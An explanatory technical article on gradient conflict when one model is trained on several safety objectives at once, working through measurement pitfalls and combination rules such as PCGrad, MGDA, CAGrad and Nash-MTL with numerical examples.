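# Gradient Conflict Between Multiple Safety Objectives in a Single Model

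## What it means for safety objectives to conflict during training

Gradient conflict occurs when a neural network is learning several goals at once and an adjustment that would improve it on one goal would make it worse on another. Much of the early work on it concerned image recognition and simulated robots. It matters for AI safety because developers train a single model to be honest, decline dangerous requests, keep personal data private and withstand inputs built to fool it, all by adjusting the same parameters.

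Those numbers are the model's weights, and a language model of modest size has several billion of them. To train for a goal, a developer must first express it as an objective. This can be a loss, a score that falls as the model does better on examples, or a reward, which rises. Negating one gives the other. Harmlessness, for example, can become an objective once another model can score answers for harm. The gradient of a loss is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Subtracting a small multiple of the gradient from the weights therefore lowers the loss. Training repeats this step thousands of times, each time estimating the gradient from a new small set of examples called a minibatch.

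Two objectives on shared weights have two gradients, g₁ and g₂, but the weights can make only one move per step. A first-order rule gives the effect of that move. If the weights change by −ηd, where d is a direction and η a small step size, then the loss of objective 1 changes by about

−η (g₁ · d).

The dot product g₁ · d comes from multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The objective improves when the dot product is positive and gets worse when it is negative. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (Hoang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to a model that learns several languages. A step along one language's gradient raises another language's loss whenever the dot product of the two gradients is negative. Gradient conflict is defined as this negative dot product. Researchers usually report it as a cosine similarity, the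 dot product divided by the lengths of both gradients, which runs from −1 (opposed) through 0 (at right angles) to 1 (aligned).

### How preferences become objectives

For language models, most safety objectives enter through human preferences, and the older route is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It has two stages, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, set out before adding their own method. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. The language model then writes answers of its own, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the weights so as to maximise the average of

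r(x, y) − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where r is the reward for answer y to prompt x. The second term charges a price β for drifting away from the reference model, the copy from which this stage started; KL is a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. With several objectives, developers train one reward model for each and commonly maximise a weighted sum of the rewards. The gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients, so the analysis of g₁ and g₂ carries over even where the developer only ever computes the total.

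Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the reward model and trains on the preference pairs themselves. For a prompt x with preferred answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, the loss is −log σ(m), where σ is the S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and

m = β [log π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)].

The loss falls as the model, compared with the reference model, raises the probability of the preferred answer more than that of the rejected one. Each objective can have its own labels for which answer is preferred. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, built such a dataset from pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Human annotators had picked the better summary in each pair, which set the quality label, and the shorter summary was automatically preferred for conciseness. In 60% of the 92,858 pairs, the summary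 preferred for quality was the longer one.

Swapping the labels on such a pair turns m into −m, so the pair's two gradients point in opposite directions, with a cosine of exactly −1. At the start of DPO, when the model still equals its reference, the gradients also have the same length, so an equally weighted sum is zero. Later in training, the objective that the model fits worse has the longer gradient. The conflict is weaker over a whole minibatch because the gradients also include pairs on which both labels agree.

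### When opposed gradients do harm

In a model with only two weights, two safety objectives might have the gradients g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−0.6, 0.8). Both gradients have length 1, and their cosine is −0.6, so a step along g₂ alone would make objective 1 worse. But the sum of the gradients is (0.4, 0.8), and its dot product with each gradient is 0.4, so a small step along the sum improves both objectives at the same rate.

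Tripling g₂ gives (−1.8, 2.4). This happens if a developer triples the weight of objective 2 or if its loss is on a larger scale. The cosine is still −0.6, but the sum becomes (−0.8, 2.4), whose dot product with g₁ is −0.8. Objective 1 now gets worse at every such step while objective 2 improves quickly.

The general condition takes one line. Write c for the cosine and |g| for the length of a gradient. The dot product of g₁ with the sum is

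g₁ · (g₁ + g₂) = |g₁|² + c |g₁| |g₂|,

which is negative exactly when |g₁| < −c |g₂|. At a cosine of −0.6, objective 1 suffers once the other gradient is more than about 1.67 times as long as its own. Since −c is never more than 1, two gradients of equal length cannot harm each other's objectives through their sum (at worst, at −1, they cancel), and a step can never harm both at once. With two objectives, then, opposition does its damage through unequal size. If the developer uses weights w₁ and w₂, the condition becomes w₁|g₁| < −c w₂|g₂|, so a change of weights can move the harm from one objective to the other or remove it.

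With three or more objectives, g₂ stands for the sum of all the other gradients, so objective 1 can decline even when none of them is longer than g₁. For example, if two other gradients both equal (−0.6, 0.8), neither is longer than g₁, but their sum has length 2, which is past the threshold.

*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) made the negative-cosine definition of conflict standard, but it states that conflicting gradients "are not detrimental on their own". Averaging them is the correct way to reduce the average loss. Yu and colleagues expected slow progress on the total loss when three conditions coincide: the gradients oppose each other, one is much longer than the other, and the loss has high positive curvature along the direction of the step. This is a somewhat different problem from the decline of one objective.

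The first-order rule ignores curvature and treats the loss as a straight slope. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) gives the next term in the approximation, ½η² dᵀHd, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. In the first example above, suppose the loss of objective 1 curves upward equally in every direction with strength h. The predicted change is then −0.4η + 0.4hη², so any step size above 1/h increases that loss instead of reducing it. When the losses curve sharply upward, the first-order rule overstates the gain for the dominant objective and understates the damage to the other.

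Yu and colleagues offered suggestive but fairly thin evidence for the combination. On a two-dimensional surface they designed, the widely used optimiser Adam stalled at a point where all three conditions held. They also followed two simulated robot tasks, reaching and pressing a button, through the first 100 iterations of training. Curvature was high throughout, and until the second task began to be learnable, most steps with opposed gradients also met their joint condition on angle and size. One pair of tasks cannot show how often language models meet the same conditions.

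### Conflict, trade-off and interference

Comparing models on several objectives requires an ordering that does not depend on how the objectives are weighted. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, and a model is Pareto-optimal if no other available model dominates it. Pareto optimality is hard to verify, so the theory mostly works with a local condition. A model's parameters are Pareto-stationary (Chen and colleagues write "Pareto critical") if no small step improves every objective at once. Equivalently, some weighted average of the objectives' gradients, with non-negative coefficients that add up to one, equals zero.

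For two objectives whose gradients are both non-zero, that average can vanish only if the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, at a cosine of −1. At any other angle, some direction improves both objectives. The weights in the tripled example are therefore not stationary, and a step that improves both objectives exists, but the plain sum does not find it. For this reason, methods such as PCGrad, MGDA and CAGrad replace the sum with another combination of the gradients. Every Pareto-optimal model is Pareto-stationary, as Li and colleagues note, but a Pareto-stationary model may not be Pareto-optimal. Training can stop at weights where every small change hurts at least one objective, even though a quite different set of weights would do better on all of them.

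Two objectives trade off when no model that a given architecture, dataset and budget can reach does better on one without doing worse on the other. The Reddit pairs with opposed labels contain a real trade-off, since no model can rank both summaries first. A gradient cosine of −0.6 halfway through a run doesn't establish a trade-off, because it describes only one point in training and not the whole range of reachable models.

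Interference, a third concept, occurs when one objective gets measurably worse during a training run while another improves. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) count an objective as suffering interference if it drops from its peak by more than 15% of its observed range, and by more than its ordinary step-to-step noise, while at least one other objective improves after that peak. They chose 15% because it fell in a gap in their own results between runs with one objective and runs with three, so another laboratory might reasonably choose a different threshold. The test does not use gradients, and Lu and Jiang recorded such declines while the measured cosines were mostly non-negative.

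Evidence from multi-task learning suggests that gradient conflict is a poor predictor of how a run turns out. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) measures the share of gradient pairs with a negative cosine in each epoch (one pass through the training data) and finds that it did not correlate well with the model's performance. *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* (2024) offers a partial explanation. It finds that strong conflict predictably hampers the reduction of the training loss, but that it is unclear whether this damage carries over to performance on new data. *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (Du, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) gives a more basic reason. A cosine describes only one point on the loss surface, so a negative value there does not guarantee that the second objective slows the first over a whole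 run. A step that hurts an objective now may also build features that help it later.

### Why measured cosines mislead

Even as a description of one point, the number that researchers plot is usually not the cosine of the true gradients. The first difficulty is the number of weights. Two random directions in n dimensions have a typical cosine of about 1/√n, which for four billion weights is roughly 0.00002. Near-orthogonality is thus the default, and a cosine close to zero says little about whether two objectives have anything to do with each other. By the same token a cosine of −0.05, which looks negligible on a scale from −1 to 1, may lie far outside what chance produces. (How far is hard to say, because real gradients are not random directions and probably spread over far fewer dimensions than the weight count suggests.)

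Minibatch noise is the larger problem. A measured gradient is the true gradient plus an error from the choice of examples. If the errors of two objectives are independent, they cancel on average in the dot product, but they still inflate the gradients' lengths. Suppose the average squared length of the noise is nine times that of the true gradient for each objective. Each measured gradient then has ten times the squared length it should have, so the product of the two lengths is ten times too large, and a true cosine of −0.5 is measured as −0.05. Du and colleagues answered the worry about high dimensions by arguing that noise components cancel and leave the cosine unaffected, but they cancel only in the numerator.

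The simple noise scale, defined by McCandlish and colleagues, can be used to estimate the size of this effect. Divided by the batch size, it equals the ratio of noise power to signal power. Increasing the batch size ninefold would lower the ratio in the example from 9 to 1 and bring the measured cosine to −0.25; another ninefold increase would bring it to −0.45. McCandlish and colleagues also found that the noise scale grows as the loss falls, so a drift in cosines toward zero over a run may reflect only growing noise.

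The same algebra gives a way to correct for noise, using the cosine between two gradients of the *same* objective on separate batches. With nine parts noise to one part signal, this cosine is 0.1 instead of the noiseless 1, and dividing the measured −0.05 by 0.1 recovers the true −0.5. Published work seldom reports this figure, but *Decentralized Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports a similar one. On 100 tasks that combine images and text, the gradient from 200 examples of a task had a mean cosine of 0.847 with the gradient from 1,000 examples of that task. This is fairly high agreement, but it is overstated if the 200 examples are among the 1,000, and a typical training minibatch gives a noisier gradient.

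The correction assumes that the errors in the two gradients are independent. When a developer computes both gradients from the same prompts and answers, the errors are correlated and can bias the cosine in either direction. The shared noise from an unusual example raises the cosine if it shifts both gradients in similar directions and lowers it if it shifts them in opposite directions.

Noise affects the sign of the cosine between two gradients less than its size, so Du and colleagues based most of their experiments on the sign alone, adding a second loss only when its gradient did not oppose that of the main task. Noise still hurt performance in one experiment, where a simulated agent learned to cross a grid with help from a perfect teacher. Always adding the teacher's loss worked better than checking the cosine first, because noisy estimates sometimes made the teacher's advice look harmful.

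Results also depend on which weights are included. Hoang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on eight languages and found that negative cosines clustered in certain layers, often early or late ones. A cosine over the whole model can therefore be positive even when some layers conflict sharply. Li and colleagues computed gradients on only the last layer to save memory, so their measurements may not match those taken over a full model. Sampling evenly from all the weights seems safer. *Decentralized Instruction Tuning* keeps one gradient entry in five, and the resulting cosines correlate above 0.98 with those computed from every entry.

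Finally, the actual weight update rarely matches the gradient that the researcher measured. Adam, for example, rescales each entry and mixes in a running average of past gradients. *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods* (2026) uses a toy model that treats the lag from this averaging as random noise on the step. In this model, the probability that the step conflicts with none of the objectives falls quickly as the lag grows, and it falls faster with more objectives or stronger conflict between them. The first-order rule still holds if d is the step actually taken.

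### Gradients, neurons and activations

A gradient gives the direction in which training on one objective would move the model's current weights, given a particular set of examples. Claims that two safety goals conflict often rest on other kinds of evidence, which support different conclusions.

Some researchers switch off individual neurons or reset individual weights and measure which behaviours suffer. If the same neurons matter for both truthfulness and refusal, the two goals rely on some of the same parts of the network. Gradient conflict requires some sharing, because a weight with a zero entry in either gradient adds nothing to the dot product. But sharing does not guarantee conflict, since both gradients may move a shared neuron's weights the same way. The layer-by-layer cosines of Hoang and colleagues are still gradient evidence, because they locate the opposed updates without identifying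 what those layers do.

Other researchers study activations, the values a network computes while processing an input. They might find, for example, that the pattern separating harmful from harmless requests overlaps with the pattern separating true from false statements. This overlap describes how the model currently represents its inputs, but the effect of a training step also depends on the loss. For example, swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a DPO pair reverses the direction of the gradient without changing any activations.

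## Rules for combining conflicting gradients

Several published rules replace the plain sum of the gradients with a better-chosen direction. Each rule takes every objective's gradient at one training step and returns a single update direction d. The tripled example above, with g₁ = (1, 0), g₂ = (−1.8, 2.4) and a cosine of −0.6, makes the rules easy to compare. The gain of objective i is gᵢ · d, the rate at which a small step along d lowers that objective's loss. The plain sum, (−0.8, 2.4), has gains of −0.8 and 7.2.

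### PCGrad

PCGrad, which Yu and colleagues proposed, works on pairs of gradients and leaves a pair alone if its dot product is positive or zero. If g₁ · g₂ is negative, PCGrad replaces g₁ with

g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / |g₂|²) g₂.

This subtracts the component of g₁ that lies along g₂. The remainder is at right angles to g₂, so a small step along it leaves loss 2 unchanged to first order. PCGrad then does the same to g₂, using the original g₁, and adds the two results.

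In the example, g₁ · g₂ = −1.8 and |g₂|² = 9. The projected gradients are therefore

g₁′ = (1, 0) + 0.2 × (−1.8, 2.4) = (0.64, 0.48)

g₂′ = (−1.8, 2.4) + 1.8 × (1, 0) = (0, 2.4),

and their sum is (0.64, 2.88). The gains are 0.64 and 5.76, so both objectives improve. For any two conflicting gradients with cosine c, the gain of objective i works out as |gᵢ|²(1 − c²), which is positive unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. But the gains stand in the ratio of the squared lengths, here 9 to 1. PCGrad removes the damage and keeps most of the imbalance.

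For two convex losses, Yu and colleagues proved that PCGrad converges either to the minimum of the total loss or to weights where the cosine between the two gradients is −1. The proof requires a step size of at most 1/L, where L is an upper bound on the curvature of the total loss. At a cosine of −1, both projected gradients are zero and training stops, even if one gradient is much longer than the other. Yu and colleagues expect minibatch noise to prevent exact opposition in practice. They have a similar result for non-convex losses, where convergence slows as the cosine approaches −1.

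Another theorem in the PCGrad paper gives narrow conditions under which one PCGrad step leaves the total loss lower than one ordinary gradient step. In the example, it would require a curvature of at least 1.36 L along the ordinary step, which is impossible because L is the upper bound on curvature. At a cosine of −0.6, the theorem can apply only if one gradient is at least 5.3 times as long as the other. It also requires a step size above 2/L, so it and the convergence theorem never apply at the same time. Under its assumptions, an ordinary step of that size doesn't reduce the total loss, so the theorem compares PCGrad with a step that was already too long. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so PCGrad may well help more widely, but the theorem is not evidence that it does.

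With three or more objectives, PCGrad projects each gradient against every other gradient that it conflicts with, one at a time in random order. A later projection can bring back a conflict that an earlier one removed. For the gradients (0, 1, 0.1), (2, −1, 0.1) and (−2, −1, 0.1), a step along the third axis would improve all three objectives, but PCGrad's step makes objective 1 worse for three quarters of the possible orders. The plain sum of the gradients also makes it worse. For more than two objectives, Yu and colleagues prove convergence by assuming that PCGrad's direction has a cosine of at least ½ with the plain sum, which the method does not ensure.

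### MGDA

The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) is older. Jean-Antoine Désidéri published it in 2012, and Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, adapted it to deep networks. It looks for the direction with the largest worst-case gain:

maximise over d: minᵢ (gᵢ · d) − ½|d|².

The second term only keeps d from growing without limit. A search over billions of weights would be hopeless, but the problem has an equivalent form with one unknown per objective. Find coefficients w₁, …, w_K, none negative and adding up to one, that minimise

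|w₁g₁ + … + w_K g_K|²,

and use the resulting average as d. For two gradients drawn as arrows from the origin, the possible averages form the line segment between the arrowheads, and d is the point of the segment nearest the origin.

This geometry explains the guarantee. Suppose the nearest point d is not zero. Moving from d towards any gradient gᵢ stays among the possible averages, so it cannot bring the point closer to the origin. It follows that d · (gᵢ − d) ≥ 0, or

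gᵢ · d ≥ |d|².

Every objective therefore gains at least |d|², so d improves them all unless it is zero. If d is zero, some weighted average of the gradients is zero. For any direction e, the same weighted average of the gains gᵢ · e is then also zero, so the gains cannot all be positive. This means no direction improves every objective to first order, and the model's parameters are Pareto-stationary.

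For two objectives the coefficient on g₁ has a closed form, cut off at 0 and 1:

w₁ = (g₂ − g₁) · g₂ / |g₁ − g₂|².

In the example, the coefficient on the shorter gradient is 10.8/13.6, or about 0.79. The direction is about (0.42, 0.49), and both gains equal 0.42. Whenever MGDA gives two objectives positive coefficients, their gains are equal.

Whether equal gains are fair depends on the units of the losses. If objective 2 has a long gradient only because its loss is on a scale three times as large, a gain of 0.42 represents a third as much improvement on objective 2 as on objective 1. The shortest average also favours short gradients. For two gradients at right angles, the coefficients are inversely proportional to the squared lengths, so a gradient three times as long as the other gets a coefficient of 0.1. The bias remains even when the gradients agree. If g₁ · g₂ is larger than |g₁|²,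 g₁ gets all the weight and g₂ gets none.

Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022) report a case of this in *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*. They trained one network to label objects, estimate depth and predict the orientation of surfaces in images of indoor scenes. Compared with an equally weighted sum, MGDA reduced the mean error on surface orientation from 28.2 to 24.9 degrees, but it also lowered the score for labelling objects (the average overlap between predicted and true regions) from 39.3 to 30.5.

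MGDA can also be slow, since d is never longer than the shortest gradient. In the three-objective example, d = (0, 0, 0.1) points in exactly the right direction, but each objective gains only 0.01. Adam partly offsets this because it divides updates by their recent size, which cancels steady shrinkage, but it does not correct MGDA's bias towards short gradients.

A Pareto-stationary model need not be a good one. A model is Pareto-stationary whenever one objective has a zero gradient, because all the weight can go on that objective. Suppose a model refuses every request and its harmlessness loss is at a minimum there. The model is Pareto-stationary however unhelpful it is, and MGDA stops. MGDA can stop too early even when the objectives are fully compatible. *MGDA-DECOUPLED* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) shows this on a toy problem, where MGDA stalled on a circle of points that minimised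 one loss, although another point on the circle minimised both.

### CAGrad

PCGrad and MGDA can both come to rest at many different Pareto-stationary points, and the starting weights largely determine which. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, proposed CAGrad to remove this arbitrariness. It maximises the worst-case gain, as MGDA does, but only among directions near the average gradient g₀:

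maximise over d: minᵢ (gᵢ · d), subject to |d − g₀| ≤ ρ|g₀|.

The developer sets the radius ρ. Here too a small problem with one coefficient per objective gives the answer. Write g_w for the weighted average of the gradients with coefficients w. CAGrad picks the w that minimises g_w · g₀ + ρ|g₀||g_w| and then steps along

d = g₀ + ρ|g₀| g_w/|g_w|.

In the example, g₀ is (−0.4, 1.2) and has length 1.26, so a radius of 0.5 lets d move up to 0.63 away from it. At g₀ the gains are −0.4 for objective 1 and 3.6 for objective 2. Objective 1's gain is so much lower that CAGrad moves d the full 0.63 along g₁, to about (0.23, 1.2), where the gains are 0.23 and 2.46.

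Objective 1 needs a correction of at least 0.4, which requires a radius ρ of at least 0.32. At ρ = 0.3, objective 1 still gets slightly worse, and CAGrad, unlike MGDA, does not rule this out.

For any ρ below 1 and a small enough step size, the method is guaranteed to bring the gradient of the average loss to zero during training. The bound on how fast this happens is looser by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), which is 1.33 at ρ = 0.5 and 5.3 at ρ = 0.9. For ρ of 1 or more, the method guarantees only Pareto-stationarity. It is ordinary gradient descent at ρ = 0 and approaches MGDA as ρ goes to infinity.

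Below that threshold, CAGrad changes the optimization path but not the points where it can converge, since it stops only where the average loss is stationary. The change of path can matter a good deal in practice. On a two-dimensional test surface, gradient descent got stuck in two of five runs, while CAGrad, MGDA and PCGrad all reached the Pareto set. But if the minimum of the average loss sacrifices a safety objective, CAGrad still heads towards that minimum. Developers therefore have to express their priorities through the weights of the average. Chen and colleagues do this for language models in their method RACO, which also caps the correction because it could overshoot towards the objective with the lower weight.

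### GradNorm, Nash-MTL and FAMO

Because unequal length does much of the damage, three other methods concentrate on balancing the objectives' sizes or rates of progress.

GradNorm, from Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *GradNorm*, keeps the weighted sum and adjusts its weights during training. At every step it measures the length of each objective's weighted gradient, usually on only the last layer that the objectives share. It also computes what fraction of its initial loss each objective still has, and divides this fraction by the average over all objectives to get a relative figure sᵢ. An objective that learns slowly has an sᵢ above 1. The target length for its gradient is

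(average gradient length) × sᵢ^α,

where the developer chooses the exponent α. GradNorm nudges the weights to shrink the total gap between actual and target lengths, then rescales them so that they add up to the number of objectives.

With α = 0, all the target lengths are equal. In the example, the weights settle at 1.5 and 0.5, both weighted gradients have length 1.5, and their sum is (0.6, 1.2), which improves both objectives. GradNorm never computes an angle, so only the equal lengths protect the objectives here. A larger α makes the lengths unequal and removes that protection. The experiments on indoor scenes used α = 1.5, which gives an objective a target 2.8 times as long as the other's if it has kept twice as large a fraction of its initial loss. At a cosine of −0.6, that ratio exceeds the threshold of 1.67, and the objective that had been improving faster gets worse. On those scenes,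 GradNorm nevertheless improved all three tasks over equal weights and added about 5% to training time.

Nash-MTL, the method of Navon and colleagues, borrows from the theory of bargaining. It treats each objective as a player whose payoff is its gain, with no update at all as the outcome if the players fail to agree. John Nash showed that four axioms single out one solution to such a problem. The solution must be Pareto-optimal, must not depend on the order of the players or on the presence of options that nobody would choose, and must not change when one player's payoffs are multiplied by a constant. It is the direction, among those up to a fixed length, that maximises

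log(g₁ · d) + … + log(g_K · d).

A direction that gives any objective almost no gain scores very badly, because the logarithm falls without limit near zero. At the maximum, d is a sum of the gradients in which each coefficient is the reciprocal of that objective's gain, so an objective whose gain is reduced by the others gets a larger coefficient. In the example, the coefficients are 1.58 and 0.53, d is about (0.63, 1.26), and the gains are 0.63 and 1.90. With only two objectives, d always points the same way as the sum of the two gradients after each has been scaled to length 1, so the maximization is unnecessary for finding the direction.

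Navon and colleagues proved that, with a suitable step size, some subsequence of the weights converges to a Pareto-stationary point. They also proved that the method reaches a Pareto-optimal point when the losses are convex. They assume that the gradients are linearly independent except at Pareto-stationary points, which rules out cases such as two identical objectives.

Because of the axiom about constants, a developer cannot give harmlessness priority by tripling its loss. *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (2023) uses a version of the rule that multiplies each logarithm by a preference weight, which lets the developer set priorities.

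*FAMO* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name that aims to reduce every loss by the same percentage. The method is MGDA applied to the logarithms of the losses. The gradient of log ℓᵢ is gᵢ/ℓᵢ, so rescaling a loss does not change it. If the losses in the example are 1 and 3, the scaled gradients are (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8), and the ideal step again points along (0.4, 0.8).

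FAMO approximates this step without computing separate gradients. It trains on a weighted sum of the log losses, with one adjustable weight per objective, and measures every loss again after each update. The drop in each log loss approximates, to first order, the dot product that MGDA would have needed, so FAMO uses it to shift weight from the objectives that improved fastest to those that lagged.

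This shortcut weakens the guarantee. Liu, Feng and colleagues analyse only the limit of very small steps, where FAMO can stop only at stationary points of the sum of the log losses. The method also requires positive losses and depends on a decay constant that discounts old evidence. One of the four image and molecule datasets needed a constant ten times as large as the others did, probably because one of its losses was close to zero from the start.

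Results on another of these datasets suggest that differences in the scale of the losses can matter more than the angle between gradients. The task was to predict 11 properties of molecules, whose losses differ greatly in size. Errors averaged 178% above those of separately trained models with the plain sum, 126% with PCGrad, 121% with MGDA and 113% with CAGrad. Minimising the sum of the log losses, which does not adjust for conflict, reduced the excess to 78%. Nash-MTL reduced it to 62% and FAMO to 58.5%.

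The table below gives each rule's direction in the running example. Because the directions differ in length, the table shows the gains from a step of length 1.

| Rule | Direction d | Gain of objective 1 | Gain of objective 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (−0.8, 2.4) | −0.32 | 2.85 |
| CAGrad, ρ = 0.5 | (0.23, 1.2) | 0.19 | 2.01 |
| PCGrad | (0.64, 2.88) | 0.22 | 1.95 |
| Nash-MTL | (0.63, 1.26) | 0.45 | 1.34 |
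| MGDA | (0.42, 0.49) | 0.65 | 0.65 |

GradNorm with α = 0 and FAMO with losses of 1 and 3 produce the same gains as Nash-MTL. Objective 1 gains more and objective 2 gains less further down the table. No row is mathematically the correct one, and a developer who picks a rule is also choosing a balance between the objectives.

### Backward passes and memory

A weighted sum needs only one backward pass (the computation that turns a loss into a gradient) because the developer can add the losses first. PCGrad, MGDA, CAGrad and Nash-MTL need a separate backward pass and a stored gradient for each objective. Choosing the coefficients takes little computation by comparison, because it requires only the dot products of the gradients with each other and with themselves, which is ten numbers for four objectives.

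On a benchmark of ten simulated robot tasks, Navon and colleagues measured 7.3 seconds per training episode for the plain sum, 9.7 for PCGrad, 20.9 for CAGrad and 40.7 for Nash-MTL. Recomputing Nash-MTL's coefficients only once every 100 steps cut its time to 7.9 seconds, and its success rate fell from 91% to 87%. Those success rates are less certain than the timings, because when Liu, Feng and colleagues reran Nash-MTL on the same benchmark, it succeeded about 80% of the time at either frequency.

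Another shortcut, used by Liu, Liu and colleagues, is to compute separate gradients for a random subset of the objectives and treat the rest as one objective. Sener and Koltun apply MGDA to gradients with respect to the network's shared internal representation rather than its shared weights, because a single backward pass can compute these for all objectives. Their version assumes that each objective has its own output layers, but a language model trained to be both honest and harmless typically uses the same output layers for both. Even where the assumption holds, this substitution can reduce performance, as it did dramatically for Nash-MTL.

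For large language models, memory is the tighter limit. At two bytes per number, the gradient of a model with eight billion weights takes 16 gigabytes, so four objectives need 64 gigabytes for gradients alone. Training software normally avoids holding even one full gradient on a single processor. It splits the gradient into blocks and combines each block across processors as soon as that block is ready. If a rule needs complete gradients, every processor must instead keep all its blocks until the backward pass ends.

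Hoang and colleagues therefore apply MGDA, CAGrad or PCGrad to each block separately, so the extra memory is never more than one block, however many objectives there are. They proved that any non-zero step still improves every objective, which is MGDA's central guarantee, but the stopping condition is weaker. Suppose two blocks hold one weight each, and the full gradients are (1, 1) and (−1, −3). Within each block the two entries have opposite signs, so some weighted average of them is zero and block-by-block MGDA stops. Ordinary MGDA would step along (0.4, −0.2) and improve both objectives.

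In experiments on eight languages and four models with four to eight billion weights, all three rules beat ordinary fine-tuning with language-balanced batches on every model, by 0.8 to 1.8 points on average over four tests. The rules finished within 0.7 points of each other on every model, so the choice among them seems to matter little, at least for this kind of training.

### Noisy gradients

The guarantees of PCGrad, MGDA and CAGrad described above assume exact gradients, but training uses minibatch estimates. A plain sum of the gradients still works well because the errors cancel over many steps. MGDA computes its coefficients from the same noisy gradients it combines, so its errors may not cancel. *Federated Communication-Efficient Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) cites a 2022 demonstration that MGDA can fail to converge for this reason.

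A rule that guarantees improvement on every minibatch may not improve either objective overall. Suppose a model has a single weight and five equally likely minibatches. The two objectives' gradients are 10 and −1 on two of the minibatches, −1 and 10 on another two, and −1 and −1 on the fifth. Both objectives have a true gradient of 3.4, so they agree completely. But on four of the five minibatches the gradients have opposite signs, and MGDA takes no step. On the fifth, its combined gradient is −1. The average is therefore −0.2, which has the opposite sign from the true gradient, so following it raises both losses. PCGrad fails in the same way. CAGrad with a radius of 0.5 averages 1.5, which lowers both losses, because it has to stay near the average gradient of each minibatch. The numbers are contrived, and larger batches would remove the problem.

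In very large models, noise has a milder effect on PCGrad because it pulls measured cosines towards zero. At a measured cosine of −0.05, PCGrad removes from each gradient a component only 5% as long as that gradient, so the step is nearly the plain sum. Without the removal, objective 1 would still improve on that minibatch unless the other gradient were more than 20 times as long as its own.

### How Adam can reverse a conflict

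Most large models are trained with Adam, which divides each entry of the update by the typical recent size of that entry. Yu and colleagues compute PCGrad's direction d and pass it to Adam in place of the usual gradient. The weights therefore do not move along d, and the dot products PCGrad checked are no longer the relevant ones.

If g₁ = (1, 1) and g₂ = (1, −2), their dot product is 1 − 2 = −1, so they conflict. If the second entry has recently been ten times as large as the first, Adam scales the two entries by (1, 0.1). A step for objective 2 alone then moves along (1, −0.2), and the gain for objective 1 is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Training on objective 2 therefore helps objective 1, even though the raw gradients conflict.

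Adam can also reintroduce harm that a rule has removed. Under the same scaling, PCGrad's direction in the running example changes from (0.64, 2.88) to (0.64, 0.288), and the gain of objective 2 drops from 5.76 to −0.46. After scaling, the steps of MGDA, CAGrad and Nash-MTL also make objective 2 worse. This happens because objective 2 depended on movement in the second entry, which Adam cut to a tenth.

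An implementation can correct for Adam's scaling by multiplying every gradient entry by the square root of its scaling factor, applying the rule, and multiplying the result by the same square roots again. The rule's dot products then match the actual gains. In the running example, rescaling changes the cosine between the gradients from −0.6 to −0.92, and MGDA's step becomes about (0.07, 0.08), with a gain of 0.07 for each objective. This correction doesn't account for Adam's running average of past gradients.

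## Whether these rules beat a tuned weighted sum

A rule such as PCGrad or CAGrad is worth the extra computation only if it produces a better model than a weighted sum does. Researchers in general multi-task learning have argued for years about whether such rules do, mostly using image and robotics benchmarks.

### The gains first claimed

The most striking early results came from Meta-World, a benchmark in which one network learns to control a simulated robot arm in tasks such as opening a door. Yu and colleagues reported that with PCGrad, the network learned all ten tasks in the small version and about 70% of the 50 tasks in the large one. With ordinary joint training, it learned fewer than half in either version. On the indoor scenes, PCGrad combined with an existing network design gave the best score on eight of nine measures.

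A year later, Liu and colleagues reported further gains for CAGrad. On the indoor scenes, joint training with equal weights was 5.6% worse on average than training a separate model for each task. PCGrad cut this gap to 4.0%, MGDA to 1.4% and CAGrad to 0.2%. On the ten robot tasks, ordinary joint training succeeded 49% of the time, PCGrad 72%, CAGrad 83% and separately trained agents 90%.

These comparisons did little to tune the weighted sum. Liu and colleagues tried nine values of CAGrad's radius on each image dataset but kept the loss weights equal for every method. On CelebA, a set of 200,000 photographs of faces with 40 yes-or-no labels each, Yu and colleagues compared PCGrad's error of 8.69% with 8.95% for MGDA and did not report a weighted sum. PCGrad also solved all ten robot tasks in Yu and colleagues' paper but had a success rate of only 72% on them in Liu and colleagues' paper,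 so details of the set-up probably mattered about as much as the choice of rule.

### The challenge of 2022

Two groups re-examined these results in 2022. In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues compared the simplest sum, with every weight fixed at 1, against MGDA, PCGrad, GradDrop and IMTL. GradDrop randomly masks gradient entries where the tasks' gradients differ in sign, and IMTL searches for an update at the same angle to every gradient. The comparison also included a method that draws new random loss weights at every step.

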